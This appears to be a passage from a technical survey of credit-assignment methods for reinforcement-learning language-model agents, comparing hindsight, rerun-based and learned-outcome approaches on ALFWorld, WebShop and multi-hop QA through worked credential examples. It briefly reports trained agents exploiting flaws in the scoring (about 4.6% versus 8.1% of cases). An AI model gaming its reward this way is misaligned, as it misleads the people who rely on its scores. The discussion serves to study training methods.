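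The repair is only partial because a prompted score is not a true hindsight probability. Knowing the outcome should, on average, make the agent's actions easier to guess, so true hindsight probabilities for the actions taken should tend to be at least as high as the original ones. In RELACE's WebShop training, the hindsight score averaged only 0.24 over the first ten steps, while the ordinary action score averaged 0.92 over the first 50 steps. The hindsight prompt replaces the task description with an instruction to reach the final page, which probably made many of the earlier actions unlikely under the model.

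If the new prompt lowers all scores by the same factor, dividing by the episode's mean corrects for it. But routine actions may be affected less than others. A routine action that scored 0.99 under both prompts would have a ratio of 1 in an episode whose average ratio might be near 0.26, so it would get the maximum weight of 1.2. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

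### What RELACE's ablation isolates

The ablation on WebShop used the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weight on the discounted return | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GiGPO) | 73.8% |
| Hindsight score only | 75.8% |
| RELACE's normalised ratio | 79.4% |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence that HCAPO's missing denominator matters. The difference of 3.6 points is suggestive, but RELACE's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, and the variant in the middle row also seems to omit the limits and the division by the episode mean. A fourth variant of RELACE weighted the action's return but not the returns it was compared with, and its success rate was only 60.9%.

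The comparison with GiGPO is less clear because RELACE used a discount factor of 0.6 and GiGPO used 0.95. With a factor of 0.6, finishing one step sooner raises the value of an action by 67%, whereas going from the lowest hindsight weight to the highest raises it by 50%. Before it averages adjacent steps, RELACE therefore ranks successful actions from the same state mainly by how soon success followed. Running GiGPO with a factor of 0.6 would show how much of the improvement comes from the lower discount factor.

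The three papers report these success rates with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: new method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| RELACE | 83.3% | 97.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% |

GraphHCA and RELACE do about equally well. GRPO's results differ by up to ten points between papers, so small differences between methods reported in separate papers mean little. RELACE's double scoring took about 8% of training time, similar to HCAPO's extra pass.

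Two other methods from October 2026 address related weaknesses. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) also compares scores with and without later information, but it hides the observation immediately after an action because that observation could reveal the action. TreeHCA, which Mukherjee and colleagues developed for question answering, measures how each turn changes the probability of the reference answer. It then returns to turns that lowered this probability, tries alternatives from the same point and continues one of them to the end. This produces actual outcomes for the alternatives instead of relying only on how plausible they look.

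### Do plausible actions have larger effects?

An action can be plausible in a successful episode because it helped, because the agent always does it, or because it looks like something a competent agent would do. Zhang's survey therefore classifies scores based on this plausibility as proxies unless researchers have checked them against the results of real interventions. It adds that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate an action's contribution from luck.

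*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested a score adapted from HCAPO against the measured effects of actions in ALFWorld, using an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent. Zhang returned the simulator to selected steps, ran the original action and four alternatives, and compared how often the agent then succeeded. Zhang then ranked the steps within each episode by this measured effect and by the score. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.109 to 0.081. Each action had only three continuations, so noise could hide a real relationship. With 16 continuations per action, the median was 0.20, but the interval ran from −0.32 to 0.60.

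The audit also used the scores to choose one of four steps at which to try something different after a failure. In 23 of 30 failures, the step with the lowest HCAPO-style score was also the one where the agent had been least confident, compared with about seven or eight expected if the two rankings were unrelated. That much agreement would be expected if the score mostly measures ordinary plausibility. Removing the hindsight information from the prompt did not measurably change how often the agent recovered, although a second test, with an interval from −5.0 to +3.1 percentage points, does not rule out a modest effect.

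A brief training comparison was also inconclusive. After six updates, the agent trained with hindsight information succeeded in 70 of 128 tasks and the agent trained without it in 72. Only 7 of the 96 groups in the hindsight run contained episodes with different rewards, so the agent had little to learn from.

Higher success rates do not settle the question either. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained ALFWorld agents to also predict the next observation. With one seed, the agent trained to predict real observations succeeded in 68.6% of tasks, but versions trained to predict shuffled or random text averaged 78.8%. The benefit came from the additional training updates, not from what the agent was predicting. These experiments did not involve hindsight credit, but shuffling the hindsight scores within each episode would be a similar control and easy to add. The papers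 on HCAPO, GraphHCA and RELACE do not report such a test.

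## Testing an agent's steps by removing or replacing them

Haiyue Zhang's audit measured the effects of actions by rerunning ALFWorld from earlier steps. A training algorithm can assign credit the same way, by changing one step, continuing the episode, and comparing the result with that of keeping the original step.

The continuation can come from three places:

| Continuation | What the difference estimates | Cost |
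|---|---|---|
| The restored environment, with the agent running again | The step's average effect, compared with the chosen replacement | Model calls and environment steps for every continuation |
| A language model that imagines the rest | The effect that the model expects | Model calls, but no environment steps |
| A learned outcome model | The effect that past episodes lead it to predict | Training, then one quick prediction per alternative |

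Testing every step with reruns takes a lot of computation. For a 50-step episode, eight reruns per step make 50 × 8 = 400 reruns. A rerun from the first step takes 50 steps and one from the last step takes a single step, so the average length is 25.5 steps. The test therefore takes about 10,200 steps, 204 times as many as the episode itself.

Eight reruns, four with the original action and four with the replacement, also give only a rough estimate. In the credential example, an agent that holds the credential succeeds 80% of the time whether or not it copies the files. The two groups would still have different numbers of successes in 64% of tests, and copying would look helpful in half of those and harmful in the other half. Using the same random numbers for both groups reduces this noise if the environment allows it.

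### What a rerun has to restore

According to Zhang's survey, rerunning a task with one step replaced measures that step's effect only if both versions start from the same state and use the same later policy, time limit and scoring. The average difference between their scores is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect relative to that replacement, under that policy.

Restoring the text of the conversation may not be enough. Suppose an agent faces one of two equally common servers, and a note in its memory, missing from the log, identifies which one. The agent requests a credential on server A, makes no request on server B, and always succeeds. If the request was essential on A and would have been harmless on B, its average effect on success is +0.5. If it was unnecessary on A and would have locked the agent out on B, the average effect is −0.5. The log is identical in both cases, so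 it can't show whether requesting helps or hurts on average.

Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. Even feeding the same text back into a language model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation.

### C3: replacing one message in a team

Chen, Sun and colleagues introduced C3 in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (March 2026). C3 tests the messages that language-model agents send one another. It freezes the current policy, returns to the point before a message, and samples alternative messages from that policy. The frozen agents then finish the task from each alternative. A message's credit is its average return minus the average return of the other alternatives.

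Because the replacements come from the policy itself, this credit estimates the advantage. In the credential example, it would average +0.3 for a request and 0 for copying.

To check C3's accuracy, Chen and colleagues ran 16 new continuations for each alternative in a two-agent team. C3's rankings, based on four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the rankings from the new runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on C3's reruns. Two separate sets of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best achievable score.

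The rankings were much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each decision in half and compared how the two halves ranked the alternatives. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the alternatives differed less in value in longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, the opening message hardly affected the result. By the paper's noise formula, reaching a correlation of 0.64 in that chain would take roughly 50 times as many continuations. A single agent that takes 50 turns may have the same problem if its later turns can make up for an early choice.

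For each training question, C3 used two messages from the first agent and four replies to each. This gives eight continuations from 10 messages, while eight separate runs would take 16. Averaged over five seeds, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 512-token limit reached 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, and 69.3% with MAPPO, which uses a critic. With a 2,048-token limit and one trained model per method, C3 gained 2.3 points over the starting model across four benchmarks and MAPPO gained 1.2, while MAGRPO's training became unstable.

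### CVT-RL and the choice of which steps to check

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* introduced CVT-RL in June 2026. The method changes an episode by deleting a step, replacing it with one similar in meaning, substituting different evidence, or altering a tool's output. A frozen policy then continues the episode, and a validity check screens the interventions.

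CVT-RL averaged 78.9% success across long-document questions, ALFWorld, science experiments and web tasks. A baseline with the same counterfactual information averaged 75.4%, and one with the same computing budget but no causal credit averaged 71.8%. Human reviewers estimated that CVT-RL exploited flaws in the scoring in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the baseline with the same information.

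*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, substantially changes the method, now called PCCC-RL, and no longer trains on deletions or altered evidence. PCCC-RL returns to a saved point and compares the agent's action with a permitted alternative, chosen using only what came before that point. The agent answers questions by searching, reading and verifying passages, and succeeds only if both the answer and the full set of supporting evidence are correct.

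To save computation, PCCC-RL reruns only some steps. A predictor first gives every step a provisional credit, d. The method then reruns the step with a known probability, q, and observes the difference in outcome, D. The final credit is

d, if the method does not rerun the step

d + (D − d)/q, if it does

Suppose the predictor wrongly gives copying a credit of +0.2, a rerun shows no difference, and the method checks a quarter of such steps. Copying gets +0.2 when unchecked and 0.2 − 0.2/0.25 = −0.6 when checked. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0, the correct credit. The correction removes the predictor's bias but adds noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in this example. In one diagnostic batch, the 1% of steps with the largest weighted credits accounted for 26% of the total size of the update.

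Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight seeds and the same number of generated tokens for each method:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% | 48.1% |
| Predictor trained on reruns, no correction | 52.5% | 33.0% | 50.4% |
| C3, adapted to one agent | 55.8% | 35.9% | 52.4% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% | 52.2% |

C3 and PCCC-RL, which use rerun results directly, both did better than the predictor, but the differences between them were smaller than the variation between seeds. PCCC-RL's agents also repeated identical tool calls less often. On MuSiQue, repeats made up 6.0% of their actions, compared with 9.5% for an agent trained without reruns.

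In the ablations on MuSiQue, using only the predictor lowered the score by 2.3 points, and uniformly choosing which steps to rerun lowered it by 1.0. But with more computation, selective checking no longer scored higher than uniform reruns. At the highest budget all the methods reached, uniform reruns scored 39.5% and PCCC-RL scored 36.8%, although both results varied by more than three points between seeds. The benefit of correcting the credit also took many updates to appear. After a single update from identical data, corrected credit had no detectable advantage over uncorrected credit.

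### Imagined continuations

If the environment can't be restored, a language model could predict what would have happened next from the episode up to the changed step. HCAPO instead scores how plausible the original action was, without simulating an alternative.

Zhang warns that such a continuation shows what would happen according to the model, which may differ from what would actually happen. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with a credential and 20% without it. If the model predicts 50% success without it, the credential's estimated effect will be 0.3 instead of 0.6. If the model associates copying files with careful work, it may predict more failures when the copying is removed, and so give credit to an incidental habit. Generating more continuations makes the estimate more consistent but does not correct the model's error.

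*Look Back* (2026) shows that a learned simulator can work in a simple setting. The agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and tries to choose the same number, while random noise shifts its choice. One in four training outcomes came from the environment, and a diffusion model generated the rest. A model that kept the noise from the original attempt did as well as true counterfactuals when both used the same numbers of real and imagined outcomes. The simulator only had to predict a single number in this task, which is much easier than predicting 40 turns of tool use.

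To calibrate imagined continuations, researchers would need to actually rerun a random sample of steps, including some that the model scores as useless. For each step, they would restore the state, run the original action and the replacement several times, and compare the measured difference in outcome with the imagined one. They would check whether the two differences match in direction and size, and whether the model ranks the steps correctly.

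If each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the credential example, 32 pairs of reruns measure a step's effect with a standard error of 0.1. Testing 100 steps this way would take 6,400 reruns, as many as testing every step of 16 episodes with eight reruns per step. The researchers would also have to repeat the check during training, because a step's effect depends on what the agent does afterwards.

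Meng and colleagues checked PCCC-RL's credit on a much larger scale, with 4,096 pairs of reruns at each of 128 decision points, or more than a million continuations. The credit's correlation with the rerun results was about 0.95, but each estimate they tested was an average over 256 repetitions of the method, which makes it far less noisy than the credit from a single training batch.

### TRACER: a learned outcome model for individual tools

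*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned outcome model to decide how much of each tool's output an agent should keep when its context gets too long. The agent answers business questions with database queries and other tools. If it discards too much, it has to call a tool again. TRACER trains only the rule for keeping or discarding text and leaves the agent unchanged.

The outcome model is a small neural network that predicts how many tool calls the agent will repeat, how many tokens it will use and whether it will succeed. For each tool output, TRACER compares the model's predictions for the chosen cut with those for keeping the output in full. The credit is the saving from the cut minus any harm the model predicts the cut will cause later. Once trained, the model makes one prediction per alternative, so the agent doesn't have to be rerun. TRACER also keeps a uniform penalty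 for repeated calls in case the model is wrong.

An ablation tested TRACER with and without its outcome model. When a language model summarised the outputs, adding the outcome model raised success from 76.2% to 81.0%. With two other ways of shortening the outputs, the gains were 2.2 and 3.5 points. The test set had 40 questions, so the largest gain corresponds to about two questions.

Lin and colleagues also compared the predictions with real reruns. They returned the agent to a saved point and ran it both with the chosen cut and with one output kept in full, using three matched random seeds. The predicted and measured differences had a rank correlation of 0.66, and 84% had the same sign. This is good evidence that the model predicts how a cut affects repeated calls and token use. It is weaker evidence about success, because the counterfactual credit counts only those two quantities and not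 the model's prediction of success.

TRACER also assigns credit only for keeping information, not for acquiring it. For example, it could learn that the agent should keep a credential in its context, but not that the agent should request one.

### What to put in the step's place

A step's credit depends on what replaces it, just as Shapley credit depends on the baseline policy. Requesting the credential has an effect of +0.6 compared with making no request, zero compared with a reworded request that also obtains the credential, and +0.8 compared with a bad request that locks the account and makes success impossible. Altering the server's reply instead of the request tests how much the agent depends on the reply.

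For training, the replacement must not depend on the action it replaces. In an extreme case described by Meng and colleagues, the replacement is always the action itself, so every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing, however accurate the reruns are. A replacement that rewords the agent's request causes nearly the same problem. In their ablation, letting the replacement depend on the action lowered MuSiQue success by 1.5 points.

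Deleting a step avoids having to choose another action, but the evaluator must still decide what happens in its place. If the agent gets another turn, it may request the credential after all, and the deletion will appear to have no effect. An empty message prevents this but creates a history the agents would rarely see in normal use. Chen and colleagues point out that this changes what later agents read. A message could then get credit for keeping the conversation coherent, even if its content was useless.

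*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced CCPO, which removes an entire agent. One agent writes some reasoning and another gives the answer. The first agent's credit starts from the team's score minus the second agent's score when it answers alone, so reasoning that doesn't change the score earns zero. With GRPO, CCPO improved MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over shared credit for four models, but results on other benchmarks were mixed. On AMC23, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. CCPO also used extra evaluations, so the methods did not have equal computing budgets.

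*TrajEvolve* (2026) removes a step and replays the agent's remaining actions exactly as recorded. It labels the step necessary if the task then fails and redundant if it still succeeds. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent spent four steps looking in two unrelated drawers, and the method correctly labeled those steps redundant. The test needs only one replay per step and no new text from the language model. It works only for successful episodes, so TrajEvolve trains a separate model to find the first mistake in failed ones.

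Removing a step and replaying the other recorded actions can miss the value of steps that gather information. Suppose an agent looks up a password in a file and types it into a login page. If we remove the lookup, the replayed login still works because the recorded action contains the password. The lookup would therefore seem redundant, although the agent couldn't have logged in without it. Letting the agent choose its later actions again would reveal the lookup's value.

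### Two credentials when one is enough

Suppose an agent obtains two credentials and then copies some files. Either credential raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, and having both is no better than having one. Removing one leaves the other, so the chance stays at 0.8 and each credential looks useless. Removing both lowers the chance to 0.2.

TrajEvolve's procedure leaves out the steps it has already found redundant. If it tested the credentials in order, it would label the first redundant and the second necessary. Testing them in reverse would swap the labels. A Shapley split treats them equally by averaging over the orders in which they could be added. Whichever credential comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3 on average:

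| Test | First credential | Second credential | Copying files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each step separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove steps in order, leaving out redundant ones | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley split | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing steps one at a time gives them too much total credit when both are necessary. If the agent needs both a username and a password, removing either one loses the whole benefit of 0.6, so the two credits add up to 1.2.

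Giving each credential zero credit isn't necessarily wrong for training, because the first adds nothing if the agent always obtains the second. But if the agent obtained the second only half the time, leaving out the first would lower its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5. A developer who used the original tests to remove both steps, or to penalise both as wasted effort, could therefore damage the agent.

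Testing every pair of steps would reveal this kind of overlap. A 50-step episode has 1,225 pairs, so rerunning each pair eight times would take 9,800 continuations. Pairwise tests would still miss three interchangeable credentials, because removing any two leaves the third. A full Shapley calculation would cover larger groups, but it would involve about 10¹⁵ subsets of the 50 steps.

PCCC-RL's results are consistent with this difficulty. On MuSiQue questions with only one route to the evidence, it beat the uncorrected predictor by 4.4 points. On questions with several routes, the difference was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 4.7. However, the uncorrected predictor already did better on the questions with several routes, so there may also have been less room for improvement.

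## Whether these methods separate useful acquisition from incidental habits

In the credential example, a good method should give positive credit to the request and none to the copying. The table shows the credit each method assigns in an episode where the agent requests the credential, copies the files and succeeds. All figures use exact probabilities. The figures for RUDDER and regression are step rewards minus the average for the state.

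| Method | Evidence it uses | Credit for request, copying | Main source of error | Scale of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit (GRPO) | Final outcome | +0.5, +0.5 | Luck and the effects of other actions | Millions of sampled answers |
| RUDDER | Change in the forecast | +0.3, 0 | Forecasts that respond to habits or miss early steps | 52 Atari games |
| Regression on returns | Actions present in each episode | +0.3, 0 | Actions that always occur together | Simulated robots, 1,000 steps |
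| Hindsight, state form | A later state | +0.6, and 0 or +1 | Details of the state unrelated to reward | 32 Atari games |
| Hindsight, return form | Final return | +0.375, 0 | Returns that an action cannot produce | Small games, simulated robots |
| COCOA | Description of the reward | +0.6, 0 | Errors in h, rewards with many values | 100 steps, four actions |
| CCA | Later evidence about luck | 0 or +0.5, and 0 | Evidence that reveals the action | Key-to-door task |
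| Counterfactual Shapley | Simulations with actions replaced | +0.375, and 0 or +0.075 | Too few simulations, redrawn luck | 100 steps, two actions |
| HCAPO | Final state, added to a prompt | Return × 1.2, return × 0.8 | High scores for predictable actions | ALFWorld (50 steps), WebShop (15) |
| RELACE | Scores with and without the outcome | Return × 1.2, return × 0.8 | Scores that are not true probabilities | ALFWorld, WebShop |
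| GraphHCA | Success rates of the next states | +1, 0, plus GRPO's credit | Few episodes per state | ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban |
| Reruns (C3) | Outcomes after a replacement | +0.3, 0 on average | Few reruns, incomplete restoration | Two-agent mathematics |

Several figures for the request differ only because the methods treat failures differently. COCOA, for example, assigns the request +0.6 in a success and 0 in a failure, for an average of +0.3.

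HCAPO and RELACE can rank the two actions correctly, but they don't assign zero credit to the copying. The methods with the strongest guarantees have mostly been tested in the smallest experiments. According to Zhang's survey, researchers have evaluated credit assignment for language models on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, far shorter than many software tasks.

### The same average update with less noise

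Suppose a method's average credit for action a in state s is the advantage plus some number b(s) that is the same for every action. The average update in that state is then

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) [advantage(s, a) + b(s)] = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × advantage(s, a)

The b(s) term cancels, as an ordinary baseline does, which leaves REINFORCE's average gradient.

Exact versions of several methods meet this condition. RUDDER's optimal redistribution gives Q(s, a) − ψ(s), and CCA's credit averages to the advantage if the later evidence it uses is independent of the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that both hindsight forms give the same gradient, although the return form requires that every possible return can follow every action. Meulemans and colleagues prove this result for COCOA when the description it uses fully predicts the reward. Li and colleagues state it for Shapley credit, where it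 holds in the credential example but not in general.

With one adjustable parameter for the log-odds of each choice, the average gradient under all these methods is therefore 0.15 for the request and 0 for the copying, the same as under uniform credit. On average, they neither favour the request more strongly nor discourage copying. The agent does learn the useful acquisition faster, because the other actions add less noise.

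The gain can be large in long episodes. Suppose an episode contains the request and 100 habits like copying, each with its own parameter. Under uniform credit, each habit's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the combined noise exceeds the request's signal until the algorithm averages about 280 episodes. With exact COCOA credit, the habits add no noise, and the request's signal equals the noise in its own gradient after one episode.

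Less noise also changes the agent's final behaviour. When copying receives exactly zero credit, its probability stays at one half instead of drifting towards zero or one.

Two papers on game-playing agents describe this kind of accidental learning. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) reports that an agent in an investment game seemed to develop a superstition about the place where it happened to be when a delayed payment arrived. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes players that receive rewards for their teammates' actions, and the developers increased the batch size to prevent superstition. Exact credit assignment would reduce the noise from these shared rewards without needing more episodes.

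### Copying that usually follows the credential

In the original example, the agent copies files half the time, regardless of its earlier actions. Suppose it now copies them in 90% of the episodes where it has requested the credential and in 10% of the others. Copying still does not affect the reward.

Overall, the agent still copies half the time. But 80% of successes contain a request, so the share that contains copying is

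0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the state used for credit assignment omits the credential, copying is falsely credited for a success, with a coefficient of 0.74/0.5 − 1 = +0.48. Recording the credential in the state makes h and π equal, at 0.9 after a request and 0.1 without one, so the coefficient is zero.

This mistake can occur only when the policy has information that the credit method lacks. For example, the agent may read its whole conversation while the classifier for h receives only the current screen. Uniform credit avoids the mistake because copying and not copying receive the same average credit after a request. A hindsight method with an incomplete state can therefore be worse than GRPO, because it reinforces the habit on average and more data will not correct it.

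Combining probabilities from two different states is no better. If the classifier's only input is the screen, it estimates h as 0.74 in every success. Dividing this by the agent's actual probability of copying and subtracting 1 gives a coefficient of −0.18 after a request and +6.4 without one.

The state only has to account for whatever influenced the choice. The policy's current probabilities, which COCOA's classifier already receives, would remove the false credit here. A probability of 0.9 means that the agent has requested the credential, and among successes with that probability, the agent copied 90% of the time. A language-model agent's training system can compute the probability of any text the agent wrote, so it could supply the same kind of input.

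### Copying that prompts the request

Now suppose copying comes first. The agent copies half the time, then requests the credential with probability 0.9 if it has copied and 0.1 if it has not. The chance of success after copying is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The overall chance of success is 0.5, so the coefficient is again +0.48. This time it reflects a real effect, because making the agent copy would raise its chance of success from 0.26 to 0.74. The environment doesn't respond to the copied files, but copying leads the agent to request the credential.

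All the exact methods reinforce copying here, and the agent can come to rely on copying as a prompt to request the credential before it learns to request it without copying. With a separate parameter for each choice, the average update at first raises the log-odds of copying more than four times as fast as the log-odds of requesting the credential when the agent hasn't copied. If training follows these average updates, by the time the agent copies in 90% of episodes, it requests the credential in only about 14% of the episodes where it hasn't copied.

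This kind of copying affects the reward but gains nothing from the environment, so it is neither a useful acquisition nor an incidental habit. A language-model agent does something similar when it writes "check access first" in a plan and then follows the plan. If a developer made the agent always request the credential, the copying would immediately lose its value.

The log alone is not enough to establish that copying has this effect. The same record could come from two older policies, one taking each action about 95% of the time and the other about 5%, without either action influencing the other. Pooling their episodes would give copying a false coefficient of +0.48, the same kind of error that affected RUDDER's forecasts.

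A developer can separate these explanations by forcing the agent to copy in some reruns and not in others, then letting it continue freely. The results would differ by 0.48 if copying prompts the request and would not differ if it doesn't. Replaying the recorded later actions instead would show no difference in either case, because the request would happen anyway. Letting the agent continue tests whether copying helps this agent, while replaying the recorded actions tests whether the files themselves matter.

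### A habit that never varies

If the agent always copies the files, π is 1 and h is 1 for every outcome, so copying gets zero credit. Exact credit no longer reinforces the habit, but doesn't remove it. The log also contains no episodes without copying for comparison.

An agent that copies 99% of the time is in almost the same position. It occasionally skips the copying, but skipping earns no more reward, so the average update for both choices is zero. Removing the habit requires a reason to prefer the shorter episode, such as a penalty for each step or tool call. Discounting can also favor the shorter episode, as it did for the wasted step under GraphHCA.

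A small penalty weakens a firm habit slowly. If copying carries a penalty of 0.01, the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of copying is −0.01 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of copying. This gradient is about 25 times smaller in magnitude at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Reducing the probability of copying from 99% to 50% would take about 490 times as long as raising the probability of the request from 50% to 90%. Forcing the agent to skip copying in some episodes would provide more evidence, but the algorithm would have to correct for the forced choices when updating the policy.

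Language models make unnecessary tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school-level mathematics questions that they could usually answer without tools. Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per question, compared with 0.86 for six open models. This comparison is weak because the averages cover different base models, and the four trained models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09 calls per question.

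A training experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives better evidence. When they rewarded efficient tool use as well as correct answers, tool calls fell by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers had left these calls in place. They changed the reward rather than how the algorithm assigned it, and the example suggests a developer would need to do the same.

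### A spare credential that rarely matters

Suppose an agent that already has its main credential can also obtain a spare. The main one fails in 5% of episodes, and the agent then cannot succeed without the spare. The chance of success is 0.80 with the spare and 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without it. If the agent obtains the spare half the time, the value of the state is 0.78 and obtaining it has an advantage of +0.02.

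The return has a standard deviation of 0.4 when the agent has the spare. For the average credit of +0.02 to stand two standard errors above zero, the algorithm therefore needs

(2 × 0.4 / 0.02)² = 1,600 episodes with the spare

The original request, with an advantage of +0.3, needs about seven episodes. Comparing success rates with and without the spare is a little more efficient and takes about 1,700 episodes, split evenly between the two conditions.

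Hindsight methods still face this requirement because they have to learn h from the same episodes. The spare appears in 51.3% of successes and 45.5% of failures, compared with 50% of all episodes. Failures are rarer but provide most of the evidence. A method that estimates h only from successes would need about 7,800 episodes to distinguish 51.3% from 50%. Treating failure as an outcome too would bring this back to about 1,700. COCOA-reward ignores rewards of zero, so a developer could make it include failures by scoring them as −0.5 and successes as +0.5.

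Reruns have the same difficulty. Measuring the difference of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 860 runs with the spare and 860 without it. Current practice uses far fewer. Haiyue Zhang's audit of ALFWorld used 16 reruns per action, and the interval for the effect excluded zero for only three of 172 steps. The median interval was 0.589 wide. When the whole procedure was repeated, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.736, but the two rankings of the steps correlated at only 0.330. The large effects were fairly reproducible, but the order of the many small ones was mostly uncertain.

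The spare is still a useful acquisition because having it raises the chance of later reward, even though the agent doesn't need it in 95% of episodes. From only a few hundred episodes, it would be almost indistinguishable from an incidental habit, and a method that set small credits to zero would treat it as one.

A penalty that removes habits can also stop the agent from obtaining the spare, which is worth 0.04. A penalty of 0.01 for each extra action leaves a net benefit of 0.03. A penalty of 0.05 would remove the copying about five times as fast, but it would also teach the agent not to obtain the spare. These values don't settle whether an agent should hold spare access, since the reward may not include the security risk.

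Combining evidence from several tasks could help estimate rare effects. *BLPO* (2026) compares actions that serve the same function in different tasks, such as taking a remote control in one household task and a CD in another. In one ALFWorld case, taking the target object got negative credit within its own task, although the agent needed the object. Adding evidence from other tasks made the credit positive. The credit for choosing the requested blanket size in a failed WebShop episode also changed from negative to positive. These are two selected cases, and the method depends on grouping actions correctly. If it grouped the spare credential with the main ones, the spare would get far too much credit.

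### How a useful action spreads to tasks where it is useless

So far, each choice has had its own parameter. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that makes an action more likely in one state can also make it more likely in others. After an update with credit c and step size α in state s, the log-probability of the same action in another state s′ changes by approximately

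α × c × [∇ log π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s′)]

The product in brackets is large and positive when the network processes the two states in similar ways. The formula does not depend on whether the action is useful in s′.

Suppose half the tasks need a credential, as in the original example, and in the other half it makes no difference. The policy has one parameter for the log-odds of requesting the credential in any task, and a second that it adds only in tasks that need the credential. Both start at zero, so the agent initially requests the credential half the time in both kinds of task.

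With exact credit, requests for the credential receive zero credit in tasks that don't need it, but requests in the other tasks raise both parameters by the same amount. By the time the agent requests the credential in 90% of the tasks that need it, it also requests it in 75% of those that don't. When the first rate reaches 99%, the second is 91%. The agent acquires this useless habit even though every credit is correct, because zero credit does nothing to counteract the increase in unneeded requests.

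Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, measured something close to this in tool-using language models. They trained a model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is more useful. In one version, every factual question began with an irrelevant label that looked like a web-index reference. They then added the label to new mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web:

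| Training | DeepMath, with label | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with label | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| No label | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Label on factual questions | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Label, with a penalty for unnecessary calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model had learned a useful action and then used it where it was useless, because the two kinds of question shared a feature. Without the label, it searched on only about 1% to 3% of mathematics problems after training, so it could evidently tell most of them from factual questions.

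The effect depended on what the model had learned and on the wording of the label. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the harder mathematics problems hardly changed. Labels attached to the mathematics problems didn't lead the model to use Python on factual questions. When Yang and colleagues put code-like labels on the factual questions instead, searching increased by at most 3.5 percentage points. Searching seems to spread more easily when the label already suggests it.

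This experiment did not compare credit assignment methods. Some of the spread may come from noise in GRPO's uniform credit. But searching helped with the factual questions, so an exact method would also have reinforced it there. Better credit assignment alone would probably not have removed the effect.

The penalty removed the habit of searching on labelled mathematics problems, even though none of the problems in training carried the label. Another language model classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. A penalty of this kind would risk discouraging a model from acquiring the spare credential. A judge that sees only the task and the tool call could easily classify the spare as unnecessary, and the 0.5 penalty is more than twelve times the spare's benefit.

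### What existing tests measure

Several studies test part of this question, but a limited literature search found none that inserts useful and useless actions into long language-model episodes, compares the credit these methods assign with the actions' known effects, and then checks what the agents do in new tasks.

In Li and colleagues' SkillLuck task, a run counts as successful if the agent chooses well at the one or two steps that matter, so an agent could develop fixed habits at every other step and still succeed.

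Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage, Not Targeting* how a plausible method can miss useful acquisitions. They trained agents on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. One method gave each turn credit in proportion to its measured progress in the shop's database. In 98% of episodes, all the progress occurred at a single turn, when the agent changed the database. Success needed five to eight tool calls, including look-ups of the customer, the order and the product. The look-ups got no credit because they didn't change the database. Yet in every successful episode, the final change used values that earlier look-ups had returned.

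Before training, agents scored 0.522 on held-out checks of the final database. After one update on identical episodes, agents with uniform credit scored 0.563 and agents with progress-based credit scored 0.510. Moving the same concentrated credit to random turns gave 0.513, so information about where progress occurred had no detectable benefit. These results cover only four or five seeds.

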